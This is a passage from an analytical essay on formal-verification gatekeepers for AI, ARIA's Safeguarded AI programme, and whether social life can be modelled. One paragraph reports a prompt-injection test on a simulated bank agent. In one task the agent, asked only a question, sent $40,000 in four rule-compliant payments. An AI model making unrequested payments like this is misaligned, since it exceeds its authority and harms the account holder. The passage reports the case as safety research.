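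Sankar and colleagues have the customer confirm the exact change on a separate trusted screen. This keeps the details, but the customer has to do something new so that the program can follow what she is doing, as Philip Agre would have predicted. This is probably an improvement for most customers, but it's less convenient for someone calling from an airport on an old phone. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the screen and sometimes recorded a customer's consent incorrectly.

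Some decisions are mistakes. In the telecom policy, agents must check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. Yu and colleagues' compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. They caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. In another case, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows those passengers to upgrade their cabin, and the compiled rule refused the upgrades too. This error was harder to see because the rule that Yu and colleagues had written by hand to test the compiled ones contained the same mistake, so comparing the two didn't reveal it.

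An and colleagues conclude from a similar exercise that people should settle ambiguities. Under Ryanair's refund policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but the policy doesn't specify whether this includes those who took the delayed flight. People spent several hours correcting the formal version of this policy. In a test of 62 answers, the corrections raised the share of right answers that the service approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent and cut wrong approvals from two to none.

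Amazon has since automated some of this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes software that deduces what changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests, and rewrites descriptions that often lead to ambiguous translations. If no test covers a passenger who took the delayed flight, the software could settle how the policy treats that passenger without anyone at the airline noticing that this had been unclear.

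### An auction that met its specification

A gate can also apply a rule perfectly and still fail to prevent the harm people had in mind. Smart contracts show this. They are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money under fixed rules, so the code is the rule and most of the relevant facts are already on the blockchain.

MakerDAO is a lending system built from smart contracts. Borrowers deposit ether, a cryptocurrency, and receive dai, a currency meant to stay at one dollar. If the ether falls too far in value, a contract auctions it to repay the loan. MakerDAO's developers formally verified the core contracts by proving that the code met a mathematical specification.

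Ether lost more than a third of its value on 12 March 2020. So many people tried to trade that the network clogged and fees soared, and most of the automated bidders dropped out of MakerDAO's auctions. A few that remained had no competition and won about $8.3 million worth of ether with bids of zero.

As intended, the contracts gave the ether to the highest bidder once a set time had passed. A proof of that property holds for every possible sequence of bids, including a single bid of zero. Borrowers, however, wanted a price close to the market's, which they would get only if several bidders with money competed. That assumption about traders usually held, but it failed for many auctions at once because the same crash affected all the bidders.

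A contract could refuse any bid below half the market price. This is another rule about conduct, and a program can check it if it has a reliable source of prices. The rule would have stopped anyone from taking the ether for nothing. But no rule about bids can guarantee that somebody will want to buy, so the ether might have gone unsold while its price kept falling, and the lending system would have borne the loss.

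Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in their own gate. One of its rules, for a simulated bank, allows payments only to people whom the user has named or paid before. When they hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, the gate blocked every attempt to pay the attacker's account. But in one task, where the user had only asked a question, the agent sent $40,000 to somebody in the account's payment history, in four instalments that each complied with the rule. The researchers suggest requiring a request for each particular payment, which would close this gap, but they haven't tested it.

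### What is left of the natural limit

The natural-limit argument's premise about settled science remains plausible for models that predict outcomes, but it is false for the much simpler models needed to check rules, which contain only the present facts and a record of the past. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that gatekeepers will rarely be able to guarantee social outcomes but can control a good deal of what AI systems do in social settings.

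The housing office can't get a sound certificate that homelessness will stay below some figure, but it can install a gate that blocks any allocation that skips a family in the queue, or any eviction without the required notice. The gate is worth having because an AI that breaks these rules can seriously harm the family concerned. When councillors adopted the rules, they were predicting that the rules would keep people housed, and the gate doesn't test that prediction. A notice period is as easy to enforce as Dalrymple's 80-decibel limit, but nobody has comparable evidence about how much homelessness it prevents.

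This narrower limit does little to ease worries about the effects that Scott described. Rule checks need only written rules and facts in a form that a program can read, so gatekeepers could be used in welfare offices and clinics long before there is a settled science of society. An institution that lacks such facts can start asking people for them. It may also be tempted to present a proof that its AI followed every rule as proof that the AI is safe.

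## Whether AI can model people without simplifying their lives first

An office that needs machine-readable facts usually makes people fill in forms. A capable AI might get the same facts from letters, case notes and phone calls, and let people carry on as before. If AI could also turn that material into sound models of what people do, gatekeepers could spread into social life without much of the standardising that Scott described. Otherwise, an institution that wants a guarantee about outcomes will still have a reason to make people easier to predict.

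The depot manager could have paid an analyst to find out why the rural clinic's orders jumped, but sending the form was easier. An AI could do the analyst's work by going through a year of the nurse's calls. The depot would still have to find another 100 packs for September, but not for the other eleven months, and the nurse could keep telephoning.

### Drafting a model from untidy evidence

In the May 2026 version of Dalrymple's programme thesis, Ammann adds detail to the plan for AI systems to draft models with experts. She wants tools that help people state tacit knowledge, or knowledge spread across several people. The tools would then search for edge cases and counterexamples.

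Counterexamples can show that a model leaves out something that happens or allows something that can't. Suppose an AI drafts a model of a hospital's emergency department and replays old records through it. One patient walked out before seeing a doctor, which the model doesn't allow, so any guarantee that relies on the model is void until someone adds that possibility. The AI also finds that the model allows forty ambulances to arrive in the same minute. The staff know that the region has only twelve, so they can tighten the model.

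Old records can't show an event that has never happened. Because a language model was trained on text about many other hospitals, it can suggest possible events, such as a cyberattack that shuts down the booking system or a false rumour that brings in hundreds of worried parents. It would probably list more of them than a committee would, though nobody could prove the list complete.

AI can also mistranslate what the experts tell it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal logic usually follow the formal language's grammar but often have the wrong meaning. A verifier works from whatever formula it is given, even a wrong one, so the review warns of false assurance.

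Ammann hopes for formal models of epidemics, ecosystems and whole economies, but says that verification there may have to aim for consistency, a lower standard than correctness. A consistency check could detect that households in an economic model spend more than shops receive, but not that the model is wrong about how much households will spend next year. A gatekeeper therefore couldn't use the check to guarantee anything about the real economy.

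### Proofs became cheap first

AI has already made it much easier to prove things about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which its Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

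A small checker can confirm those lines, so people only have to read the statement of what Claude proved. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of several kinds of solver, including one as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its type. The paper warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software, and concludes that people should now focus on the specifications.

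Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise say that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, but academic researchers say much the same. Chechik and Kang, who organised a 2025 seminar on the subject, expect writing and maintaining specifications to become an essential skill for software engineers. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intentions into something a machine can check is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline.

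Some software is well suited to formal modelling. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends verifying the programs that run language models, because a language model computes its next word-fragment as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Engineers can therefore write down exactly what the program should do. The paper calls this unusual for a large software system, and a housing office has no comparable specification.

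Dickson predicted that modelling would be harder to automate with AI than proving. Events so far have followed the order he expected, but they don't show how long modelling will take to catch up. Easier proofs also change the incentives. When a proof took years of work, few offices would have considered asking for one. Now that a proof may take little work, the main obstacle is the lack of a model, which an office can fix by improving the model or by simplifying what it describes.

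### Predicting a thousand people

The best-known attempt to model particular people from their own words is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person would.

On the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes, the model matched about 69 per cent of a person's answers. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched only 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85 per cent the study became known for. A model given only a person's age, sex, race and political leaning scored about 71 per cent on this adjusted scale. The simulations were worse at predicting what people did in economic games, such as how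 much money they shared with a stranger.

This supports the hope that AI can learn about people without making them standardise anything. An interview lets people describe their lives in their own terms, and it gave the model more information than a few boxes on a form would have. But survey answers are very different from behaviour, such as what a landlord does when interest rates rise.

A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues simulated members of an American survey panel using detailed data about each person, then compared the simulations with the real people in 19 new studies. The simulations were about 75 per cent accurate, but simulations given only demographic facts did just as well. The correlation between a person's answers and those of their simulation was only about 0.2.

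A model can have high accuracy and low correlation. If 75 per cent of tenants renew their leases, a model that predicts renewal for everyone is right 75 per cent of the time but doesn't help find the tenants who will leave. The detailed data did improve the correlation, so the simulations captured some differences between individuals. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If that pattern held in a housing office, the model would be least accurate for many of the people who most need a council flat.

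Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, predicts choices instead of opinions. They took an open language model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. To test it, they measured how much probability it gave to the choices of participants it hadn't seen. In nearly every experiment, it beat the specialised models that psychologists had built. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

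Critics soon tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the original instructions in some experiments with one that told the model to always pick a particular option. Real participants would presumably have obeyed, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions.

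Both failures matter for a gatekeeper. A model with perfect memory for digits leaves out the possibility that a receptionist will mistype a long product code. A gatekeeper that approves new policies also needs to predict how people will respond to a new rule, and a model that doesn't account for a change in instructions may fail to capture this.

### From a forecast to a bound

Even an excellent forecast isn't a sound bound. Researchers score forecasts by averaging over many cases, so a model can score very well while being badly wrong about a few. A gatekeeper's model has to allow for those cases. Suppose an AI correctly predicts what 990 of a city's 1,000 landlords will do, but the other ten own a third of the flats. The AI is 99 per cent accurate, but a guarantee that treats its predictions as certain could still fail completely.

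Statisticians have a partial remedy, called conformal prediction, which turns forecasts into ranges with a known error rate. Suppose an AI forecasts the rural clinic's order each week from the nurse's calls, and the depot records how far off each forecast was. Let q be the largest error in the past n weeks. Then

P(next week's error ≤ q) ≥ n/(n + 1)

The formula assumes that the n + 1 weeks are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. The next error then has at most one chance in n + 1 of being larger than all the others. After 99 weeks, the depot can be 99 per cent sure that the next error won't exceed q. If q is 8 packs and the forecast is 50, it can set aside 58 packs instead of 200.

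This is probably the best argument that AI could relieve the pressure to standardise. The clinic doesn't need a form, and nobody needs to understand how the AI makes its forecasts. A better AI makes smaller errors, which narrows the range without weakening the guarantee. The depot would have to accept a small chance of a shortfall, but Dalrymple's framework allows that.

However, guaranteeing a very small chance of a shortfall takes a great deal of data. To reach the one in ten thousand in Dalrymple's sample specification, the depot would need 9,999 weeks of records, or about 192 years. It could instead pool a year of records from nearly 200 clinics, but the guarantee would then hold for a clinic picked at random. It would permit about one shortfall a year across all the clinics, and every one could fall on the clinic with the fruit pickers. By pooling, the depot would avoid standardising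 the clinics themselves but would still treat them as alike in its statistics.

The assumption that weeks are exchangeable can also fail. Ninety-nine weeks contain only one or two harvests. And if the nurse learns that the depot sets aside stock according to how worried she sounds, she may start to sound more worried. A runtime monitor could detect that errors were exceeding q too often, but only after some patients had gone without supplies.

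Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, starts from the same difficulty. He argues that a guardrail for AI must model the social world as well as the physical one, because AI's unforeseen effects involve people at least as much as objects. He calls this a daunting research challenge, since theories of human behaviour rarely have clear limits and often imply that people can't be predicted. He proposes accepting theories that give broad probabilities to many outcomes, which may mean blocking more of what an AI proposes. Such a guardrail could accurately reflect how uncertain human behaviour is and still block too many proposals for the housing office to use it.

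### A model too large to audit

Even if AI produces a rich and accurate model of a city's housing, people still have to audit it. If the model is a neural network like Centaur, the auditors have no reason to think that reading its 70 billion parameters would help.

Worden illustrates the problem with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 test problems right, an engineer knows only that it works for those 120, and the next answer could be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because it follows a short method that an engineer can prove correct for every pair of numbers. Worden holds that the only theory of a large neural network is the list of its connection weights, which nobody can use except by running the network.

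He goes too far when he says that nobody can prove anything general about a network. Researchers have proved, for instance, that small changes to an input can't flip the output of certain networks. But those proofs are about the network itself, and a proof that a housing model never predicts a negative number of tenants wouldn't show that its predictions about tenants are accurate.

The model could instead consist of rules in readable language. Suppose an AI writes 50,000 of them, covering lodgers, carers, students who go home in the summer and landlords who sell when a parent dies. At five minutes a rule, one auditor would need about two and a half years to read them all, and many would be out of date by then. The auditor could read 500 rules in about a week, but cutting the list to 500 would mean merging the carer with the lodger and the student, much as Beckmann's assistants put every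 tree in the forest into one of five sizes.

A short model can still be sound if it is loose. "Any tenant may leave in any month" covers all these people in one rule, and an auditor can approve it at once. But a gatekeeper using that rule has to allow for every tenant leaving in the same month, so it will refuse nearly everything. A short model can be both sound and tight only if the people it describes behave in a simple way. The need for an audit therefore gives the office a reason to simplify their tenancies, even when AI could have modelled them as they were.

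Auditors could check a random sample. If they read 300 of the 50,000 rules and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, but nearly 500 rules could still be wrong. Worse, a sample can't reveal a rule that the AI failed to write. Ammann hopes for tools that direct people's attention to where it is most needed. These would help, but the auditors would then depend on a machine to decide what they skip. They could reduce that risk by having a second AI, from another developer, search for omissions.

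Another option is to divide the audit among the people the model describes. The nurse can't judge a model of the region's medicine supply, but she could quickly read the dozen rules about her own clinic, and she would notice that they left out the fruit pickers. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) offers some support for this. It treats partial understanding as unavoidable and values formal methods because they make clear what each piece of evidence covers. It also insists that people be able to inspect AI-produced evidence independently. Someone would still have to check how the parts interact and whether a clinic had described itself in a way that got it more stock.

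### What Hayek's shipper knew

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason to doubt that any central model could hold what such people know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as scattered, often contradictory fragments in different people's minds. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Official statistics can't capture what the shipper knows, because statisticians ignore differences of place and quality when they compile them.

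Hayek thought that prices solve this problem without anyone collecting the knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most never learn whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek's argument resembles Scott's account of metis, practical skill that is hard to write down, but AI affects the two differently. The shipper could easily tell a planner that a ship will leave Hull half empty on Tuesday. In 1945 the news would have reached the planner too late, along with thousands of similar reports that no office could have read in time. An AI can take in all of them within minutes. This greatly weakens the part of Hayek's argument that concerns the volume and speed of information.

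The reply on Hayek's behalf is harder to make for knowledge that people can't easily put into words, but AI can help there too. It could ask the nurse what she would do if snow were forecast and the driver were ill, then vary the case until a pattern emerged. It could also compare her answers with what she did last winter and ask about the differences. Ammann's elicitation tools have roughly this purpose, and Park found that a two-hour interview can reveal a good deal.

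The nurse forms some of her judgments only when she needs them. She may have no settled view about lending insulin in a flu epidemic until there is one, and then she'll decide by looking at the patients in her waiting room. She may also prefer not to share what she knows. If the rules forbid lending, she has a reason to leave it out of the interview, and if the depot gives more stock to clinics that report more need, an honest clinic loses out. Prices avoid some of this trouble because Hayek's shipper profits from acting on what he knows without having to tell anyone.

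Collecting such knowledge continuously would also mean listening to the nurse's calls all year. She would keep her habits, but the depot would know about all of them. Scott's worry about legibility applies to this arrangement as well as to the form, since an administrator who can see everything has less need to simplify people's lives but more power to interfere in them.

A gatekeeper can sometimes work without this knowledge. Instead of forbidding loans, the depot could limit the rural clinic and its neighbour to 120 packs a week between them and let the two nurses divide the packs as they like. The total is about as easy to verify as two separate limits of 60, and neither nurse has to explain a loan. This would keep one of the habits that the form abolished, though it wouldn't produce more insulin in September.

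### Work that a machine can mark

Institutions may have another reason to simplify their work, unrelated to proofs. AI is much better at tasks whose results a program can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They are discussing how to measure whether AI can automate AI research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

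METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR's updated tests showed continuing exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One cause is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is harder to apply where success is less well defined. It works well for code and mathematics because a program can check whether the result is right.

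One can infer that institutions will respond by making more of their work checkable, though Kapoor and colleagues do not say this. Suppose a council sends social workers to judge whether elderly people are coping at home. An AI may be poor at that judgement but excellent at confirming from photographs and records that the fridge contains food, the heating works and the prescriptions have gone through. If the council redefines "coping" as passing those tests, it can use the AI for most of the visits and save a lot of money, but a woman who has stopped speaking to her neighbours would pass even though she may not be coping.

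If this inference is right, better models of people won't remove all the pressure. The council would benefit from the checklist even without a gatekeeper, and once the checklist existed, a gatekeeper could easily enforce it.

The pressure could also fade. AI may get good enough at open-ended work that the council no longer saves anything by rewriting the job, even if AI remains better at checkable work. Councils may also keep their social workers for visits that need judgement and use AI for the paperwork. The evidence comes from research tasks, which are a poor guide to home visits. And Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which would slow the spread of checklists too.

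## How the scope of ARIA's programme has changed

ARIA's programme offers a practical test of both views, because its directors have said several times which domains they hope to cover. If gatekeepers have a natural limit, ARIA might have moved back towards engineering as its researchers encountered real problems. If the demand for guarantees reshapes social life, someone might by now have proposed reorganising an activity so that a model can represent it.

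The first thesis, which Dalrymple published in February 2024, already went beyond engineering. Its possible applications included power grids and mobile networks, but also supply chains, epidemics, clinical trials, research planning and "complex business processes". He wanted models of different domains to connect. In his examples, which depend on people, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. His criteria favoured domains without major scientific disputes, but there is no settled theory of how many people will obey a lockdown, so some of these applications were doubtful from the start.

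He also had a strategic reason to look for large industries. He hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees. In his game-theoretic sketch, this becomes rational only if the research is fast enough and produces enough economic value along the way. He estimated that people generally expected 30 years of research and 3 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI, and he hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. A demonstration on a toy problem would hardly do that, and most industries large enough to do it involve many people.

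ARIA loosened the guarantee early, in *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the August revision of the thesis. This version accepted sound bounds and also estimates that are only asymptotically correct. ARIA made the change to cover more technical approaches, and the revision doesn't link it to any new domain.

### What the funded projects model

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first round of application projects and planned £8.4 million for a second. It funded nine teams in the first round, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

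One project, SAILS, resembles the invented insulin depot. Its leaders, who run a start-up called HASH, study how AI could improve pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that they interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The modellers first asked people how they work, instead of sending everyone a form. But interviewees can describe only the habits they notice and think worth mentioning. ARIA doesn't mention interviews with patients, or with the nurses who order for them, so the models could easily miss something like the fruit pickers.

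A second project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker at Oxford, aims to provide guarantees for AI that handles business processes. It uses probabilistic models of each process and PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in such a model. For example, a clerk might return one expense claim in five for correction. If she did so at random each time, the chance of a claim coming back four times would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. If instead a fifth of claims came from one warehouse, and she returned only those, every time, because she found the staff's handwriting hard to read, she would still return one in five new claims, but the chance of four returns would be 20 per cent. A model of the process can include the warehouse, but only if somebody thinks to ask why claims come back.

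SAGEflex, also at Oxford, coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, many of them owned by households, to ease the strain on the grid. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trains a separate neural network for each device, which acts only on what it can observe locally. The training includes a model of how power flows through the local electricity network. This model represents voltages and currents, but not a driver's reasons for charging her car at six. Those reasons are mostly unnecessary for keeping a cable within its limits, but they would matter if thousands of drivers overrode the system at once, perhaps because a storm was coming.

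PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project that aims, among other things, to work out what a gatekeeper for this purpose would need. The two main outputs it lists are GradMAP and a method for AI data centres to help steady the grid's frequency. Both are useful engineering, but neither shows that a gatekeeper can account for the people who own the devices.

### Deciding what counts as safe

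A model of a grid doesn't determine how much risk of a blackout people should accept, or who should lose power first. In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million to researchers in economics, law and the social sciences to work on such questions. It suggested adapting societal risk curves, which nuclear and aviation regulators use to limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. A curve might require

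F(N) ≤ 0.1/N²

where F(N) is the expected number of accidents a year that kill at least N people. This allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and one with a hundred or more once in 100,000 years. A curve like this takes account of the size of an accident, which Dalrymple's sample specification ignores. People would still have to agree on the curve.

ARIA chose six teams. One works on AI that follows the law, which fits the finding that rules are easier to check than social outcomes. Another, at the Meaning Alignment Institute, is titled "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society", probably the clearest sign that the programme's ambitions include social life. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper from the institute, proposes "thick models of value", which would separate people's lasting values from passing preferences and represent the social setting of their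 choices. This would add detail to the model instead of simplifying people to fit it. The paper also proposes new economic mechanisms and regulatory institutions. These changes to society are meant to serve what people value, not to make verification easier.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a third team (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents a voting method for deciding which options a society should permit, such as which actions an automated grid may take without human approval. Each voter scores every option and marks the ones she finds acceptable. Under the obvious rule, which permits any option that at least half the voters accept, a majority could permit something that seriously harms a minority.

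Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, gives minorities a limited veto. A group of s voters who all reject an option can block it if

s/a > 1 − b

where a is the number of voters who accept the option, and b is the share of all the options that everyone in the group prefers to it.

For example, a town of 100 people has 20 plans for a power shortage. One plan cuts off a particular street first. The 20 people who live there reject it and the other 80 accept it, so s/a is 0.25. The street's residents can block the plan if they all prefer at least 16 of the 20 plans to it. If only ten people lived there, s/a would be about 0.11, and they would all have to prefer at least 18.

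Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 319 sets of rankings of AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 of them, majority approval let through an answer that a minority of that size should have been able to block, while their own rule never let one through.

They assume that voters are truthful, but residents who know the rule have a reason to rank the plan lower than their true preference. The rule also sets only the specification, so if the street's residents fail to block the plan, a gatekeeper still needs a world model to estimate how many people the power cut would harm. Better ways of agreeing on acceptable risk may make a guarantee more legitimate, but they don't expand what anyone can model.

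### Why ARIA changed direction

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need, with applications due by 1 October 2025. Dalrymple stopped the competition and explained why in an interview that ARIA published that November. AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. Paying a dedicated team to develop them therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose nobody.

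He decided to broaden the programme's toolkit instead. It had been aimed at controlling cyber-physical systems, and he now wanted it to cover software, hardware, systems of several AI agents and "more informal knowledge". He didn't define the last phrase, which could include a good deal of social life. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He wanted results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology.

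Early in 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second round of cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, though the existing projects could finish. It had hoped to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than giving everyone access to a general chatbot. In making that plan, ARIA had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but it now considered this assumption false.

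This change moved the programme away from supply chains and power grids as well as from anything more social. ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and doesn't say that the dropped domains had proved too hard to model, so it is weaker support for the natural limit than it appears. A firewall is easier to model than a hospital, which may have contributed to the decision, but ARIA's stated reasons would favour firewalls even if hospitals were just as easy to model.

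### What the 2026 thesis adds

By May 2026 Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. In the new thesis, Ammann confirms that the £18 million has moved to the toolkit. She thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before, so the programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient.

She names two directions in which to push, "scope" and how close verified systems get to real use. By scope she means the kinds of system that people can formally model. She wants to move from discrete states to continuous ones, from single probabilities to imprecise ones, and from pure software to software that interacts with physical processes and learned components. Expanding scope needn't bring in more of social life, because a model of a chemical plant might need all of these features, just as a model of a hospital might.

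Her appendix lists 39 possible applications. Fifteen concern software, concurrent computing or computer hardware, none of which appeared in Dalrymple's list, so the list expanded most in computing. Some new entries involve people more directly, including healthcare triage, construction scheduling and the integration of health records. The entry for complex business processes no longer appears.

Triage appears under operational decision support. Ammann's definition of a cyber-physical system covers "physical or operational processes", which is broad enough to include a hospital ward. ARIA (2025) had already used the term broadly, applying it to healthcare and research planning. Ammann says that a planning tool's recommendations might come with guarantees relative to a formal model. For example, a triage tool might guarantee that every patient marked urgent sees a doctor within an hour, as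 long as no more than 30 urgent patients arrive. This would be useful, but a nurse still decides who is urgent, and the guarantee doesn't cover a patient whom the nurse wrongly marks as not urgent.

Ammann is more cautious about macroeconomic modelling. She groups it with epidemiology, ecology and climate science, where she says the goal is for models to help people make decisions, "not certified autonomy". Because the evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain, she thinks verification there may have to be limited to checking consistency.

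### Correctness and consistency

Ammann doesn't define the two words, but logic offers a natural reading. Let M be everything that a model claims. M is consistent if there is some possible world w in which all its claims are true, and correct if they are true in the actual world w*:

consistent: ∃w (w ⊨ M)

correct: w* ⊨ M

A model must be consistent to be correct, but it can be consistent and still badly wrong. A standard epidemic model divides a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. A program can check that the model never creates or loses people as they move between these groups, but the model will pass this check even if its infection and recovery rates are wrong.

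If γ is 0.1 and β is 0.09, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average and the epidemic dies out. If β is 0.2 instead, about 80 per cent of the population catches the disease. Both models are consistent. The difference between them might depend on whether people keep visiting their relatives, which the check can't determine.

Consistency is still worth checking, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A verifier working from a contradictory model could prove any policy safe, so every gatekeeper needs at least a consistent model. A check can also compare models from different fields. If an epidemiologist assumes that offices are closed during a lockdown while a grid engineer assumes that they are using power as usual, a program can find the conflict. It would miss an error that both models share, such as assuming that nine people in ten will obey the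 lockdown when only half do.

A minister can use a consistent model sensibly by treating its forecast as one opinion among several, but a gatekeeper has to allow or refuse an action. The 2026 thesis therefore extends the toolkit, but not gatekeepers, to the economy.

### What drove the changes

By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed Safeguarded AI under a new heading, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", with new funding offered only for cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will invite further applications that year. A further £1 million was planned for the social-science strand to study the effects of these systems on society.

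The programme's scope widened mostly because its goals changed. ARIA moved from demonstrating a gatekeeper to building a general toolkit, which has more uses. Looser guarantees also contributed, most clearly in economics and the other sciences where consistency may replace correctness. There is much less evidence that better models contributed. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite rapid progress in AI as a reason to expect better modelling, but neither reports a sound model of a social domain that nobody could have built in 2024.

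Neither thesis proposes reshaping a domain to fit a model. Ammann plans tools that draw out people's tacit knowledge, which suggests fitting the model to the domain instead. She also asks whether institutions can absorb this technology without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions in line with human interests. The closest example of reshaping comes from Lindus Health (2025), a company with ARIA funding to build AI that recommends good practice to people who design clinical trials. Its announcement also describes work with a standards body on common templates for trial data, but presents this as separate from the ARIA project. Shared templates have obvious benefits for medicine even without verification.

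The lack of such proposals is only weak evidence against Scott's worry. A funder has little reason to propose reorganising a pharmacy, because the pressure to reorganise would fall on the people running it, and only after a gatekeeper started refusing their plans. The second round of applications might have put gatekeepers in places like that, but ARIA dropped it. The SAILS team may now come closest, because it is building and testing systems with industrial partners. If a verifier rejects one of the team's delivery plans, the team could go back to the people it interviewed and improve the model, or ask them to order differently.

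## Whether formal categories harm or protect the people they describe

A clinic that has to order on a form may lose the nurse's habits, but it gains a dated record it can show when a delivery doesn't arrive. Governments have sorted people into formal categories for centuries, sometimes ruining them and sometimes protecting them. That history is the best available guide to what would happen if gatekeepers made more of life fit forms that a model can represent.

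### The argument for bright lines

In the discussion below davidad's 2022 plan, a sceptic asks why an AI should have a formal specification instead of consulting people's informal judgement directly. The sceptic argues that nobody has such a specification in their head, so people would have to judge any draft informally, and they judge formal statements badly even at a few hundred lines. In reply, davidad calls informal judgement "buggy and inconsistent", because people disagree with one another and the same person may judge two equivalent cases differently. He would rather write down a property that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum for everyone, such as enough resources to maintain their previous standard of living. He adds that laws, which he sees as increasingly formal bright lines around what is definitely bad, have done a great deal to reduce bad outcomes over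 human history.

He offers no evidence for the historical claim, but part of it is easy to believe. An official who allocates flats at his discretion can favour a cousin and say that the cousin's need seemed greater. If a written rule ranks families by disability and months of waiting, a family that he wrongly passed over can prove the breach by comparing its file with the cousin's. An auditor can also test the rule on two invented families who differ only in surname, whereas testing the official this way would mean sending him fake applications without his noticing.

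However, formal categories can serve an unjust purpose. Apartheid South Africa recorded everyone's race in an official register. The legal definitions of each race were vague, but the register made it easier to enforce laws on where people could live. Law also rarely works through its text alone. A prosecutor, a judge and sometimes a jury apply a criminal statute to a defendant, and any of them may decline to do so where the result would be absurd. The history of law therefore supports combining formal rules with human judgement, whereas a verifier applies only the specification.

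### Scott's critics and his concessions

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, accepts Scott's case against central planning but complains that Hayek and Ludwig von Mises made it decades earlier and that Scott gives them little acknowledgement. More relevant here, he disputes Scott's claim that his conclusions apply to standardisation by markets as much as by states, calling it "at best undemonstrated". He argues that people buy the tasteless tomatoes developed for machine picking because they are cheap. He also finds métis throughout modern business, as in the flick of the wrist that gets a bar code to scan, and says that firms that try to design out such skill usually fail and lose their customers to firms that value it.

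If he is right, the clinic's receptionist will develop new knacks for working with the order form. That would somewhat reassure anyone worried about skill in general, but not the fruit pickers, who relied on the old arrangement.

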